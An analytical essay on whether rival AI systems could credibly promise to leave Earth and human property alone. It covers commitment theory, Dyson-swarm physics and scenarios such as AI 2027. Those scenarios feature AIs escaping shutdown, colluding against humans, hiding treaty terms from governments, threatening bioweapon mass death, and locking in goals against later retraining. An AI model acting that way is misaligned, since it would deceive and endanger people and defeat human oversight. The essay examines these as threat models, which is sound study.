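# Could rival AI systems credibly renounce claims to Earth and human holdings?

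## What a renunciation of Earth would be

Many AI researchers expect that machines will one day outperform people at practically every task, a level of ability known as superintelligence. What such a machine would do depends on its goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee those in advance. Energy, raw materials and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system would probably want more of each, including what humans now have. But humans have very little of what the Solar System offers. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, for example. Some writers find this reassuring because they expect AI systems to go where the resources are and leave Earth to humans.

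The hope becomes more definite if there are several such systems. Suppose two of them, A and B, have different goals and comparable power, and each is stronger than humanity. Without consulting any humans, A promises B not to take Earth or anything humans own, on condition that B promises the same, and both expand into space. Would A keep its promise once it saw that it could gain by breaking it? Would B have had good reason to believe A when it made the promise?

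A renunciation is an AI system's promise not to take, use or claim a specified thing. States made a similar promise about the Moon and the planets in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. No AI system has made one, and the case of A and B is hypothetical.

### Prediction, restraint and agreement

People who say that AIs "would leave Earth to us" can mean different things. Often they are making a forecast. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) wrote that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", because they will have the entire universe to expand into, while humans are suited only to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, likewise expects AIs to notice that most resources lie outside the biosphere and to spread where humans cannot follow. Ugo Bardi,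 in *The Limits to AIs*, thinks humans and AIs will compete for land until AIs find better energy in space, and that AIs "may" then leave most of Earth alone.

A forecast that AIs will leave Earth alone doesn't commit them to doing so. If an AI finds something it wants on Earth and takes it, the forecast was wrong, but no one has broken a promise. The forecast is also shaky because it assumes an AI will spare Earth if the Solar System is large enough that it would lose little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's light would slightly reduce the energy it collects, and an AI with no interest in anything living on Earth has no reason to accept even that small loss. This seems right as an answer to the forecast alone. It is a weaker objection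 to an agreement between rivals, because an AI would then also have to consider what its rival would do if it closed the gap.

Other writers have in mind an AI's restraint toward the humans in its power, which might come from a little goodwill. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that even a faint motivation to keep humans alive could prevent a great many deaths, though perhaps not if a month's delay would be a serious setback for the AI.

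Restraint might also come from greed. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025) models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and can either buy what humans make or steal it. If the AI is patient, it takes only part of the output even of people who cannot leave, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. If it has no long-term stake in humans, they can refuse to produce beyond subsistence until it pays in advance. If several AIs compete, people can flee from a harsh one to a milder one, which limits how much each AI takes. The competing AIs still renounce nothing, since they make each other no promises and each takes as much as it can without driving its humans away. Thompson's mechanisms also require human output to be worth having, which may not last.

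AIs could also agree to restraint in a bargain with humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that many small, profitable deals give both sides something to lose from conflict. In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya proposes a social contract between humans and digital agents. Because humans are a party to both arrangements, they must have something to offer or threaten. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that negotiation relies on a balance of power, which superintelligence would probably remove.

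A mutual renunciation is a bargain among AIs in which each holds back because of the others. Its attraction is that humans need no leverage over the AIs, and in principle the AIs don't have to care about humans. For the same reason, the AIs might sign a treaty that works for them but leaves humans out. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an entry in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines two AIs settling property on the terms "This is mine, and that is yours". They don't need to recognize human ownership of most of Earth, because humans could not put up much of a fight. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks AIs would still have a reason to protect human property, because if they seized it, each would have to wonder whether it was next. The two sides disagree about whether AIs could rob humans without making their own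 property less secure, and the idea of an agreement does not by itself settle that.

### What A and B would have to write down

"Leave Earth alone" is too short to be an agreement. A and B would have to settle at least these points:

- who makes the promise, and whether it binds copies and successors;
- to whom they make it;
- what it covers;
- when it starts and how long it lasts;
- how anyone would find out about a breach;
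- who responds to a breach, and with what;
- who may change the agreement or end it.

The first item is difficult because software can copy itself. *If Anyone Builds It* counts any amount of machinery as one AI so long as it does not seriously compete with itself as it grows. By that test, a million copies of A with a single aim are one promisor. If their aims diverge, they become several, and might well argue over which of them inherited the promise. Yudkowsky also observes that a lazy AI might build one that is not lazy. Similarly, A could renounce Earth and then build an AI that has renounced nothing, unless the agreement makes A answerable for whatever it builds.

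A workable renunciation would need to set how much of Earth rival AI systems may use at first and a date by which that use must shrink. The systems would begin in data centres that run on Earth's electricity, so a ban on all use of the planet from the first day would shut them down. A ban that started only after they had moved off Earth would not cover the years when their factories were multiplying here, and Redwood Research treats industrial expansion as one way a takeover could kill large numbers of people.

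Who may change the agreement depends on who is a party to it. A *party* makes the agreement, can demand that the others keep it, and must consent to changes. A landlord and tenant are both parties to a lease, so neither can change the rent partway through without the other's consent. A *beneficiary* is someone the agreement protects but who did not make it, and who may have no say in changing it. For example, a parent who names a child as the beneficiary of a life insurance policy can usually name someone else later without asking the child. If A and B make their promises only to each other, humans are beneficiaries, and A and B may be able to change the agreement without human consent.

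A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to expect the promisor to keep, even when the promisor would otherwise gain by breaking it. A tenant about to move out could save money by leaving damage unrepaired, but a deposit gives the landlord reason to expect repairs. Assadi says such commitments are difficult because parties cannot bind their future selves, and he thinks fully rational AIs would have this problem as well as people.

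A deposit works partly because a court can enforce its terms. A and B may have no authority above them, in which case they need a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each party keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The usual example is driving on the agreed side of the road, where a driver who ignores the rule is likely to crash even if no police are nearby. The AIs' problem is harder because A might gain a planet by breaking the agreement, while a driver gains nothing by using the wrong side of the road.

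### What counts as Earth

A renunciation that only kept AIs outside a boundary around Earth would fail to protect even Earth. Sunlight grows the planet's food and drives its weather, and an AI could take that light from far away. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that together catch most of the Sun's light, could orbit tens of millions of kilometres closer to the Sun than Earth does and leave Earth in the dark.

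So the promise has to restrict what AIs do far out in space. The swarm would need a gap that follows Earth, or an empty band around the whole orbit, and someone would have to keep the opening clear of drifting collectors for as long as the swarm exists. The promise also has to specify the kind of light, because collectors give off their waste heat as infrared, and Earth might still receive plenty of energy but none of the visible light that plants need. A clause guaranteeing the planet its share of "solar energy" would permit that. Yudkowsky's version of the request humans would make specifies sunlight that the shell has not turned into infrared.

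The renunciation needs separate wording on climate, because industry on the ground can ruin the climate even if the sky stays open. Extra heat equal to one per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by roughly 0.7 °C. An AI might release that much heat while keeping to its permitted patch of desert.

The promise should also specify how much of the living world it protects. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI with a slight wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people survived in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software. Such an AI could truthfully claim to have preserved humanity. Each of these outcomes takes fewer resources than preserving Earth, so if the text is vague, an AI that wants to save resources will choose the interpretation that requires the fewest.

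Human holdings include land, air and oceans, but also company shares, debts owed to people, and any assets humans have in space. A border cannot protect a share in a company that mines asteroids, because the share has no location. It is a claim on profits, and it keeps its value only while whoever runs the company goes on paying. Assadi considers a future in which human labour is obsolete and people live purely on what they own. In that future an AI could stay off Earth entirely and still ruin everyone on it by cancelling the shares. It could also dispossess people slowly and lawfully, without seizing anything. If the rules taxed land according to what a data centre could earn there, most householders would have to sell.

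Protecting Earth conflicts with protecting property when human owners want to sell land to AIs. Owners are normally free to sell. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that suitable AIs should be able to hold any kind of property a human can, and he mentions land. AIs might then buy most of Earth from willing sellers without violating anyone's rights. A renunciation of Earth would forbid AIs to own the land however they acquired it, which would deprive human owners of their richest customers. An agreement to respect "Earth and human holdings" therefore has to specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

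### What the case assumes

The question of renunciation arises only if several AI systems survive and none can dominate the others. *If Anyone Builds It* calls whether this would happen a hard question. It finds it plausible that one system breaks away from the field, or that several build a joint successor or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. Assadi expects many kinds of AI to gain power gradually. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly improves AI on a fixed stock of chips, at 5 to 10 per cent, though he calls the estimates behind that judgement extremely noisy. He accepts that if he is wrong, a lone AI that can kill humans by itself would have no instrumental reason to leave them their property. It would also have no rival to promise anything to.

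The AIs must also be able to make a promise now and be held to it later. Today's systems do not meet this condition. They control no territory and cannot legally own any, and companies run, alter and retire them at will. Assadi told AXRP that property rights make little sense for a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 but would suit AIs whose desires persist across contexts. Sekatskaya calls current reasoning models emergent agents, but she too reserves full agency for future models with continuity over time and a stable personality.

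The final assumption is that the AIs do not care enough about humans to spare Earth anyway. If they did, a promise would add little. But if A and B are nearly indifferent to humans, they need some reason to negotiate over Earth. It could be slight goodwill on one side, or the fear of precedent that Assadi describes. Or A may prefer that humans, rather than B, have the planet.

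## Proposals in which AIs take space and humans keep Earth

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed using taxes to get the most powerful machines off Earth. In his forecast for around 2050, robots run companies without human staff, and humans live on pensions funded by company taxes. Robots can't vote, so humans still write the tax laws, and tax is each company's largest expense.

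In Moravec's scenario, voters put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth. A company can't simply close them, because it needs huge research projects to satisfy demanding customers and keep ahead of its competitors. So it sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where the colony builds a laboratory from local materials and sends product designs back to the company. Moravec thinks the Moon may be off limits, especially to companies that would change how it looks.

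Moravec would also write laws into the companies' software, perhaps all of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, so that a company would accept its own destruction rather than break them. He still expects an occasional rogue, through accident or human malice. "Police" clauses would require law-abiding companies to deny services to a rogue or use force against it. The same clauses could oblige them to defend Earth against threats from elsewhere in the Solar System. Antitrust rules would split any company that grew too large, because the others could not police a dominant company.

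None of these companies renounces Earth. They leave because staying is expensive, and they could come back if voters cut the tax. Moravec requires a renunciation only from people who want to become more than human. The law inside the companies' software does not bind biological humans, and he worries that one who turned into a superhuman machine might trample the planet, on purpose or by accident. People could therefore improve their health, strength and intelligence only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal status as a human, including police protection, a subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money for a comfortable homestead in space, where they could do as they pleased. Voters might let one copy of the person stay behind, modified to prefer staying.

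Moravec's proposal comes close to a renunciation of Earth, and human voters are a party to it. But the homesteader promises only not to live on Earth. Moravec offers it complete freedom in space, "without further help or hindrance from home", so it could keep that promise while building something that blocked Earth's sunlight.

Moravec himself expects the companies' inbuilt laws to have less influence far from home. If a parent firm fails, its asteroid laboratory carries on with no customers and no taxes. It will rarely meet a situation that the laws cover, and they will matter less and less as it redesigns itself without voters to direct the changes. Former humans never had such laws. Moravec calls both groups "Exes". He expects some of them to defend territory near the planets or close to the Sun, and he thinks an Ex that falls behind its neighbours will probably become raw material for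 one of them.

In Moravec's account, reputation is the main restraint on an Ex. Exes live a very long time and can remember billions of others, so one that cheats will struggle to find partners. This gives Exes a good reason to deal honestly with each other, but it protects humans only if robbing humans would also alarm other Exes. Assadi expects AIs to react that way to the seizure of human property. Each Ex also has a constitution of basic principles that it rarely changes, and Moravec thinks former companies would probably keep much of corporate law in theirs. But he expects constitutions to evolve and the more effective ones to spread, so a rule against harming Earth would last only if it didn't put the Exes that kept it at a disadvantage.

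The scheme could also fail on Earth. Moravec expects companies to model human minds in growing detail and to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the taxes. He is describing salesmanship, but a company with this skill might find it cheaper to talk voters out of the tax than to move to an asteroid.

### Departures without a promise

Other writers expect AIs to leave Earth without legal pressure. The physicist Frank Tipler, the Edge contributor who wrote that AIs will "never look back," argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that science depends on the free and peaceful exchange of ideas, so any AI able to adapt to space will have a peaceful temperament. He also thinks AIs will have no more wish to return to Earth than humans have to return to the East African Rift Valley, where the species began. But in the nineteenth century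 Europeans, whose distant ancestors had left Africa, went back and divided most of it among themselves.

Tipler does not expect humans to keep Earth forever. The Sun will one day engulf it, and he thinks the last humans will then have to become "downloads", minds running on computers, to survive.

In a 2017 keynote reported by TelecomTV, Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would set their own goals, begin spreading into space this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He offered humans the chance to "feel beauty" in being part of a larger process.

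Bardi compares AIs and humans to trees and grass, which compete for light, but grass also grows high on mountains, where it is too cold for trees. AIs run on solar power, and solar panels do poorly in wet tropical forests, under persistent cloud and at high latitudes. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the planet's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Under his proposal, most AIs would be in space, humans would have the temperate and polar regions, and AIs would perhaps keep some land near the equator.

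The humans in this future are not well off. They live by recycling the ruins of their civilisation, possibly as farmers, and do not expand into space. AIs mine whatever minerals people have not already taken. Bardi thinks AIs might want organic compounds that living cells make better than any factory, which would give them a reason to keep the climate stable. He also hopes that a superior intelligence will be merciful. But none of these forecasts includes a promise by the AIs, so if better solar panels made northern farmland worth having, humans could not hold the AIs to the treeline.

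### Two rivals build a successor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a set of fictional scenarios by a group of forecasters about how superintelligence might arrive, and it includes negotiations between AIs. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In late 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is *misaligned*, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe both as forecasts and recommend neither.

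In the race ending, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, Agent-5, which soon effectively runs OpenBrain. Only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, realises what is happening, because it would do the same. The two AIs want somewhat different things but agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and an arms race follows.

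In 2029 the AIs propose to jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, that wants both America and China to flourish, and to have both countries replace their old AIs with it. International monitors watch both countries swap their chips. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, which do not include human flourishing. After the swap, it has no rival left to exchange promises with.

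Consensus-1's expansion counts against the forecasts that AIs will leave Earth, because it needs an enormous industry there before it can go to space. By early 2030 its factories have filled the special economic zones that governments set aside for them, along with large parts of the ocean. It gets permission to build in human areas and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are in the way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. By 2035 it has turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the Sun. If this sequence is at all realistic, humans are in most danger before the AIs leave.

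Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that Earth could survive if it were special to Agent-4, an AI in their story, since Mercury and the asteroids could supply the material instead. In the story itself, the planet ends up covered in laboratories and particle colliders, and bioengineered creatures descended from humans sit in offices approving of the results. The note offers little comfort, because an AI that valued Earth might preserve something but would decide for itself what to preserve.

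### The weaker AI takes a share of space

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and spends months building AIs whose reasoning its researchers can read, leading to Safer-4, a superintelligence that shares its American overseers' goals. China does not take the same care, so its DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and it is in effect running China's negotiations.

In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits, in a form it could later deny, that it doesn't care about China. It wants power, computing hardware and interesting research tasks, and it asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 doesn't much care what happens to Earth, so Safer-4 can do almost anything it likes there. DeepCent-2 will agree to the overthrow of the Chinese government in exchange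 for a few per cent more of the resources in space.

In this deal, America's side gets Earth and most of space, so the familiar summary, in which AIs take space and humans keep Earth, fits it badly. DeepCent-2 also gives up Earth to another AI rather than to the people who live there. The Chinese public has no say in the deal, and DeepCent-2 is willing to betray the Chinese government for a few per cent more.

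Because the two AIs do not trust each other, they design a system, also called Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose this time is to enforce their treaty, whatever orders or retraining it may later receive. They then design chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, starting with the most important. A country that tried to cheat when 30 per cent of its chips had changed over would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure and all of its adversary's. Either side can hide a few data centres, but once most of its chips run Consensus-1, its own machines will track them down.

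Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody could build such a system today. Building one requires knowing how to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. They argue that anyone who can do that can make a treaty its goal. But this means a treaty is available only after someone has solved the problem that makes it necessary. In the story, the AIs have solved that problem, but the humans, at least in China, have not.

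Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells China only about a decoy, a public peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the Americans might expose DeepCent-2 by telling China the story under an AI lie detector. They answer that China wouldn't trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and that DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one.

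By around 2030, the AIs have arranged a bloodless coup in China, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. People begin to settle the Solar System. It isn't clear, though, which humans have kept Earth. A committee of ten to twenty company executives and government officials controls Safer-4, and in an appendix Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee would ever return that power to elected institutions.

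### Three AIs divide space

The AI Futures Project returned to the subject in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In his comments on the new scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo concedes that the slowdown ending has a flaw, which is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when the humans switch it off. Agent-4 fights back in the new scenario.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with DeepCent's AI, which becomes Deep-2. After the United States orders it shut down, Agent-4 releases itself on the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. Through these governments, Agent-4 gains some control over drones and missiles, and it works with terrorist groups on biological weapons. The United States meanwhile concentrates its computing power on Elara-3, a well-aligned system from another company.

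In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Agent-4 and Deep-2 hope for a war that would wreck human defences, but the American response is measured. The two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and Elara-3 will soon outgrow them. So they contact it directly and offer to leave Earth to it if it agrees to split the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 would get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 would look after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2's share is twice Agent-4's because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership.

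Humans get a worse bargain here than in the slowdown ending, although their AI is on the stronger side in both. Safer-4 got most of space there, but Elara-3 gets a quarter because it cares whether people die and Agent-4 and Deep-2 can threaten mass death. Elara-3 also prefers a small, certain share to a gamble on a large one, while its opponents will risk destruction for a chance at whole galaxies. Humans get a deal at all because an AI cares about them, but that concern also lets its opponents demand more in exchange for sparing them.

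Humans have leverage in the scenario because America has most of the computing power, Elara-3 would probably win an all-out conflict, and no AI has broken into any country's nuclear command. The treaty also requires the White House's cooperation, because it involves shutting down data centres that the White House controls. Elara-3 reports the entire negotiation, and officials accept because they see no better option. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about a public arms control treaty but leave out the division of space.

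Enforcement is painful at first. Governments switch off roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and search for hidden data centres and laboratories. This gives them time to manufacture chips that run only the new arbiter, again named Consensus-1. After about a year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. It then limits the speed of AI development and secretly guarantees each AI its share of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built the secret agreement into its goals. In the following decades they leave Earth and terraform planets, and humans settle their own part of space.

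Kokotajlo found the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes the scenario seriously because similar treaties often emerge in his group's role-playing exercises, though he thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. The scenario's main author finds it about as plausible that the deal collapses as that it holds, and chose the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. The main author admits that he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios shouldn't count as independent support for an arbiter, and the general objections to an arbiter apply to both.

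### Whether humans are still in charge

A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected to "The illusion that the Humans remain the Admins". The commenter argued that as Consensus-1 takes over more of the planet's affairs, its decisions will become too many and too complex for officials to audit, so they will only be able to ratify them. The commenter expects Consensus-1 to conclude that its human overseers are the greatest threat to stability and to give them only a simulation of control, "a Toy Steering Wheel".

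This objection partly misreads the scenario. Consensus-1's job is to enforce a treaty, not to pursue global stability, and humans receive a quarter of space rather than being confined to a comfortable terrarium on Earth. The reader's point about auditing still holds. In the scenario, many world leaders wrongly trust Consensus-1, which eventually betrays them. They sign because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is and because the AIs are far better at deception than they are at detecting it. Even the White House knows only what Elara-3 reports, and it could not tell an honest report from a clever deception unless it already knew that Elara-3 was honest.

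Another reader asked how Agent-4 and Deep-2 could prove their strength to Elara-3 while hiding their weapons programmes. This is a serious problem for the story, because a threat works only if the other side believes it, and showing Elara-3 the weapons would help it destroy them. The scenario avoids this problem by having Elara-3 already suspect the truth. The same reader asked why other countries would join a treaty without knowing its real purpose or enforcer, and why they wouldn't be suspicious of America giving up its lead.

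### Comparing the terms

Moravec's homestead scheme and the fictional scenarios settle some of the points that A and B would have to write down.

| | Space homestead (1993) | Race ending (2025) | Slowdown ending (2025) | Division of space (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up Earth | A person who becomes a superhuman machine | Nobody | DeepCent-2 | Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| Who receives the promise | Human voters | Nobody | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
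| What the promisor gets | Money and freedom in space | A successor that shares its goals | The smaller share of space | 25% of space for Agent-4, 50% for Deep-2 |
| When the terms take hold | When the person converts | When the successor replaces both AIs | Over several months, as new chips replace old ones | After about a year of making new chips |
| Who responds to a breach | Law-abiding companies | Nobody, because the successor has no rival | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
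| Which humans know the terms | All voters | None | The White House | The highest levels of the US government |

Moravec's homestead is the only arrangement in which the promise is made to humans, and the only one that ordinary humans could read before it took effect. Its enforcement is the weakest, because it depends on companies continuing to obey laws that weaken with distance. The fictional treaties have a much stronger enforcer, but AIs write the terms and most of humanity never sees them.

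Neither treaty defines Earth, and the 2026 treaty doesn't exclude the sunlight that Earth depends on from Deep-2's half of space. Neither treaty covers property, so someone in Shanghai with a house and some savings has only whatever protection Safer-4 or Elara-3 chooses to provide. The slowdown treaty doesn't allow amendments, since Consensus-1 must put it ahead of any later orders. That would stop both the AIs from going back on the deal and humans from correcting any flaws in it.

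In these stories, the AIs give up little by promising to leave Earth alone, because DeepCent-2, Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't care much about the planet. They put nearly all their effort into protecting their shares of space, which they do want. But this indifference is hard to reconcile with the race ending, where Consensus-1 takes half its goals from DeepCent-2 and covers the prairies with factories as soon as nobody can stop it. DeepCent-2 presumably has the same use for the land in the slowdown ending, but gives up Earth because Safer-4 is stronger and will give it part of space in return.

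## What sparing Earth would cost the AIs

Measured in sunlight, DeepCent-2 gives up very little when it trades away Earth. The Sun shines equally in all directions, and at Earth's distance d its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks as much of that light as a flat disc of area πR². Its share is the disc divided by the sphere:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R/2d)²

R is about 6,371 km and d is about 149.6 million km, so the share is roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an entry in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the same ratio, but the percentage next to it is a hundred times too large. Losing that share would set an industry that doubles every year back by about a fiftieth of a second.

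### The hole and the heat

A real Dyson swarm would have to give up more than Earth's share of the sunlight. The Sun appears as a disc in Earth's sky, and Earth gets its usual light only if no collector covers any part of that disc. If the collectors orbit halfway between the Sun and Earth, they must leave a gap about 700,000 km wide, which is one part in 180,000 of the area of the sphere they occupy. The gap would let through about 12,000 times the light that Earth receives. Most of it would miss Earth, and the AIs could catch that light, but they would need to build another layer of collectors farther out.

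The hole is hard to keep in line with Earth because objects nearer the Sun orbit faster. A collector at half Earth's distance goes round in about 129 days. If it orbits in the same plane as Earth, it passes between Earth and the Sun roughly every 200 days. Each collector therefore has to turn edge-on or steer aside when it reaches the hole, and the AIs can't avoid this by leaving a few collectors out. Keeping a band empty around the whole of Earth's orbit would require collectors to hover on the pressure of sunlight, because every free orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of Earth's orbit or lies in it.

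The swarm would also give off nearly all the energy it collects as waste heat. If it radiates that heat evenly, Earth receives about as much energy in infrared as it used to receive in sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the hole. Doubling the energy Earth receives would warm it by more than 50 °C, on the same simple calculation that gives 0.7 °C for an extra one per cent. According to the online companion, the panels would overheat Earth unless someone aimed their heat carefully. The AIs could point their radiators elsewhere, or put a screen near Earth that reflects infrared and lets visible light through.

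The AIs could also close the swarm completely and light Earth with lamps. They would then not need to leave a hole for sunlight, but whoever ran the lamps could turn them off.

### Why the promise costs most at the start

The discussion so far applies to AIs that already have a swarm. When AIs start out, practically all the industry they can use is on Earth, including the power stations, chip factories and rockets they would need to leave.

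If industrial capacity in space starts at 1 per cent of Earth's and doubles every year while Earth's stays fixed, Earth's share of the total after t years is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × 2ᵗ).

| Years after the start | Earth's share of all industry |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 7 | 44% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 13 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.01% |
| 38 | Less than one part in 2.2 billion |

The starting figures are invented. If space industry doubled every six months, Earth's share would fall to 1 per cent in under seven years. If it doubled every five years, that would take 66 years. Whatever the pace, the share an AI gives up by renouncing Earth falls from nearly everything at the start to very little decades later.

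The example also understates what an AI would give up, because it assumes that Earth's industry stays fixed. Factories on Earth could multiply too, and an AI that keeps its promise has to hold them back. Suppose it could otherwise have doubled all its industry each year. It would have started with 101 units (100 on Earth and one in space), but now it can multiply only the one in space, which sets it back by almost seven years. The setback would be much smaller if Earth's existing factories spent those years making machines for space, so A and B would care a great deal about whether their agreement allowed that.

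Living things are also worth more to an AI early on. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an AI indifferent to humans could burn the biosphere for fuel as well as harvest the Sun's energy. He recalls, without having rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, an AI confined to Earth would get a one-time gain equal to about ten days of the planet's sunlight. A finished Dyson swarm would collect the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second.

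### What the AIs lose by waiting

A seven-year setback would hardly matter to an AI with plans for other galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilisation loses by setting out late. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light sent today can never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three parts in 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. Waiting a million years would lose one part in 5,000.

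At that rate, the AIs would lose about one part in 700 million by waiting seven years. Ord's figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that this isn't settled science.

On Ord's figures, an AI that can travel between galaxies would lose more by leaving one second late than by letting Earth keep its sunlight permanently. Ord gives the power of the sunlight that Earth intercepts as 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the power of all the starlight in the affectable universe as 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

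The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay the AIs by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover for Redwood Research put the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. By Ord's reckoning, a month's delay would lose the AIs one part in 60 billion. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives his estimate from a model of how AI industry would grow, and the delay depends heavily on how much the AIs may do on Earth before they leave.

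How much the AIs would lose by sparing Earth also depends on how patient they are. An AI that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4 per cent, hundreds of millions of times Ord's figure for the same month. Greenblatt makes an exception for impatient AIs, and adds that they would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

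If all the AIs wait, together they lose one part in 60 billion, but an AI that waits while a rival keeps growing can lose much more. If A waits for a month while B keeps doubling every year, B gains a lead of about 6 per cent, and if A waits for a year, B ends up twice A's size. Christiano says in his comment that going a few days faster does little for AIs as a whole but can get one of them a much larger share. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because AIs at war may need to develop quickly or seize what humans have.

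A mutual renunciation could remove most of this loss. If A and B both slow down by a month, neither loses ground to the other, and the delay itself matters too little to worry either of them. Ord remarks that a year's wait is worthwhile if it improves a civilisation's chance of getting under way by one part in 5 billion, and A could reason in the same way about avoiding a war with B. But the agreement also makes cheating attractive, because A gets the lead if B slows down and A secretly doesn't.

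### Whether a small price is enough

Suppose the agreement holds, or the AIs have already finished their swarm, so that sparing Earth would take only about a billionth of their resources. Yudkowsky argues that humans still couldn't count on the AIs to spare it. He compares them to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. One part in 2.2 billion of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and nobody can count on receiving $77 from him just because he wouldn't miss it. If he bought everything that costs $77, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more possible purchases than that. The online companion gives a more everyday example: you don't keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, even though it would be almost no trouble.

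Comparing humans to a stranger asking Arnault for a gift is a little unfair, because humans want to keep sunlight they already have. People usually think robbing someone is worse than refusing them a gift. But an indifferent AI wouldn't mind robbing people, so this distinction doesn't support the argument that it would spare Earth because doing so takes few resources.

Humans might offer to pay for their sunlight. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that the law doesn't show that trading with someone is always more profitable than taking their land, citing Europeans and Native Americans as an example. To buy back their $77 of sunlight, humans would need to use it to make something that an AI valued more than what the AI could make with it. This would be surprising if the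 AI is better at nearly everything.

Yudkowsky has a further argument that seems to me weaker than the rest.

He argues that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could run their bodies on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the size of the Solar System is irrelevant. But the size does affect how much an AI would have to care about humans to spare Earth, even though it can't make the AI care about them. An AI would have to care a great deal to let humans have its only planet, but only slightly if it had billions of times as much energy.

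In his comment, Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on things like treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and he sees many ways it could end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it. Because the AI would gain so little by killing humans, even a tiny preference for sparing them would be enough.

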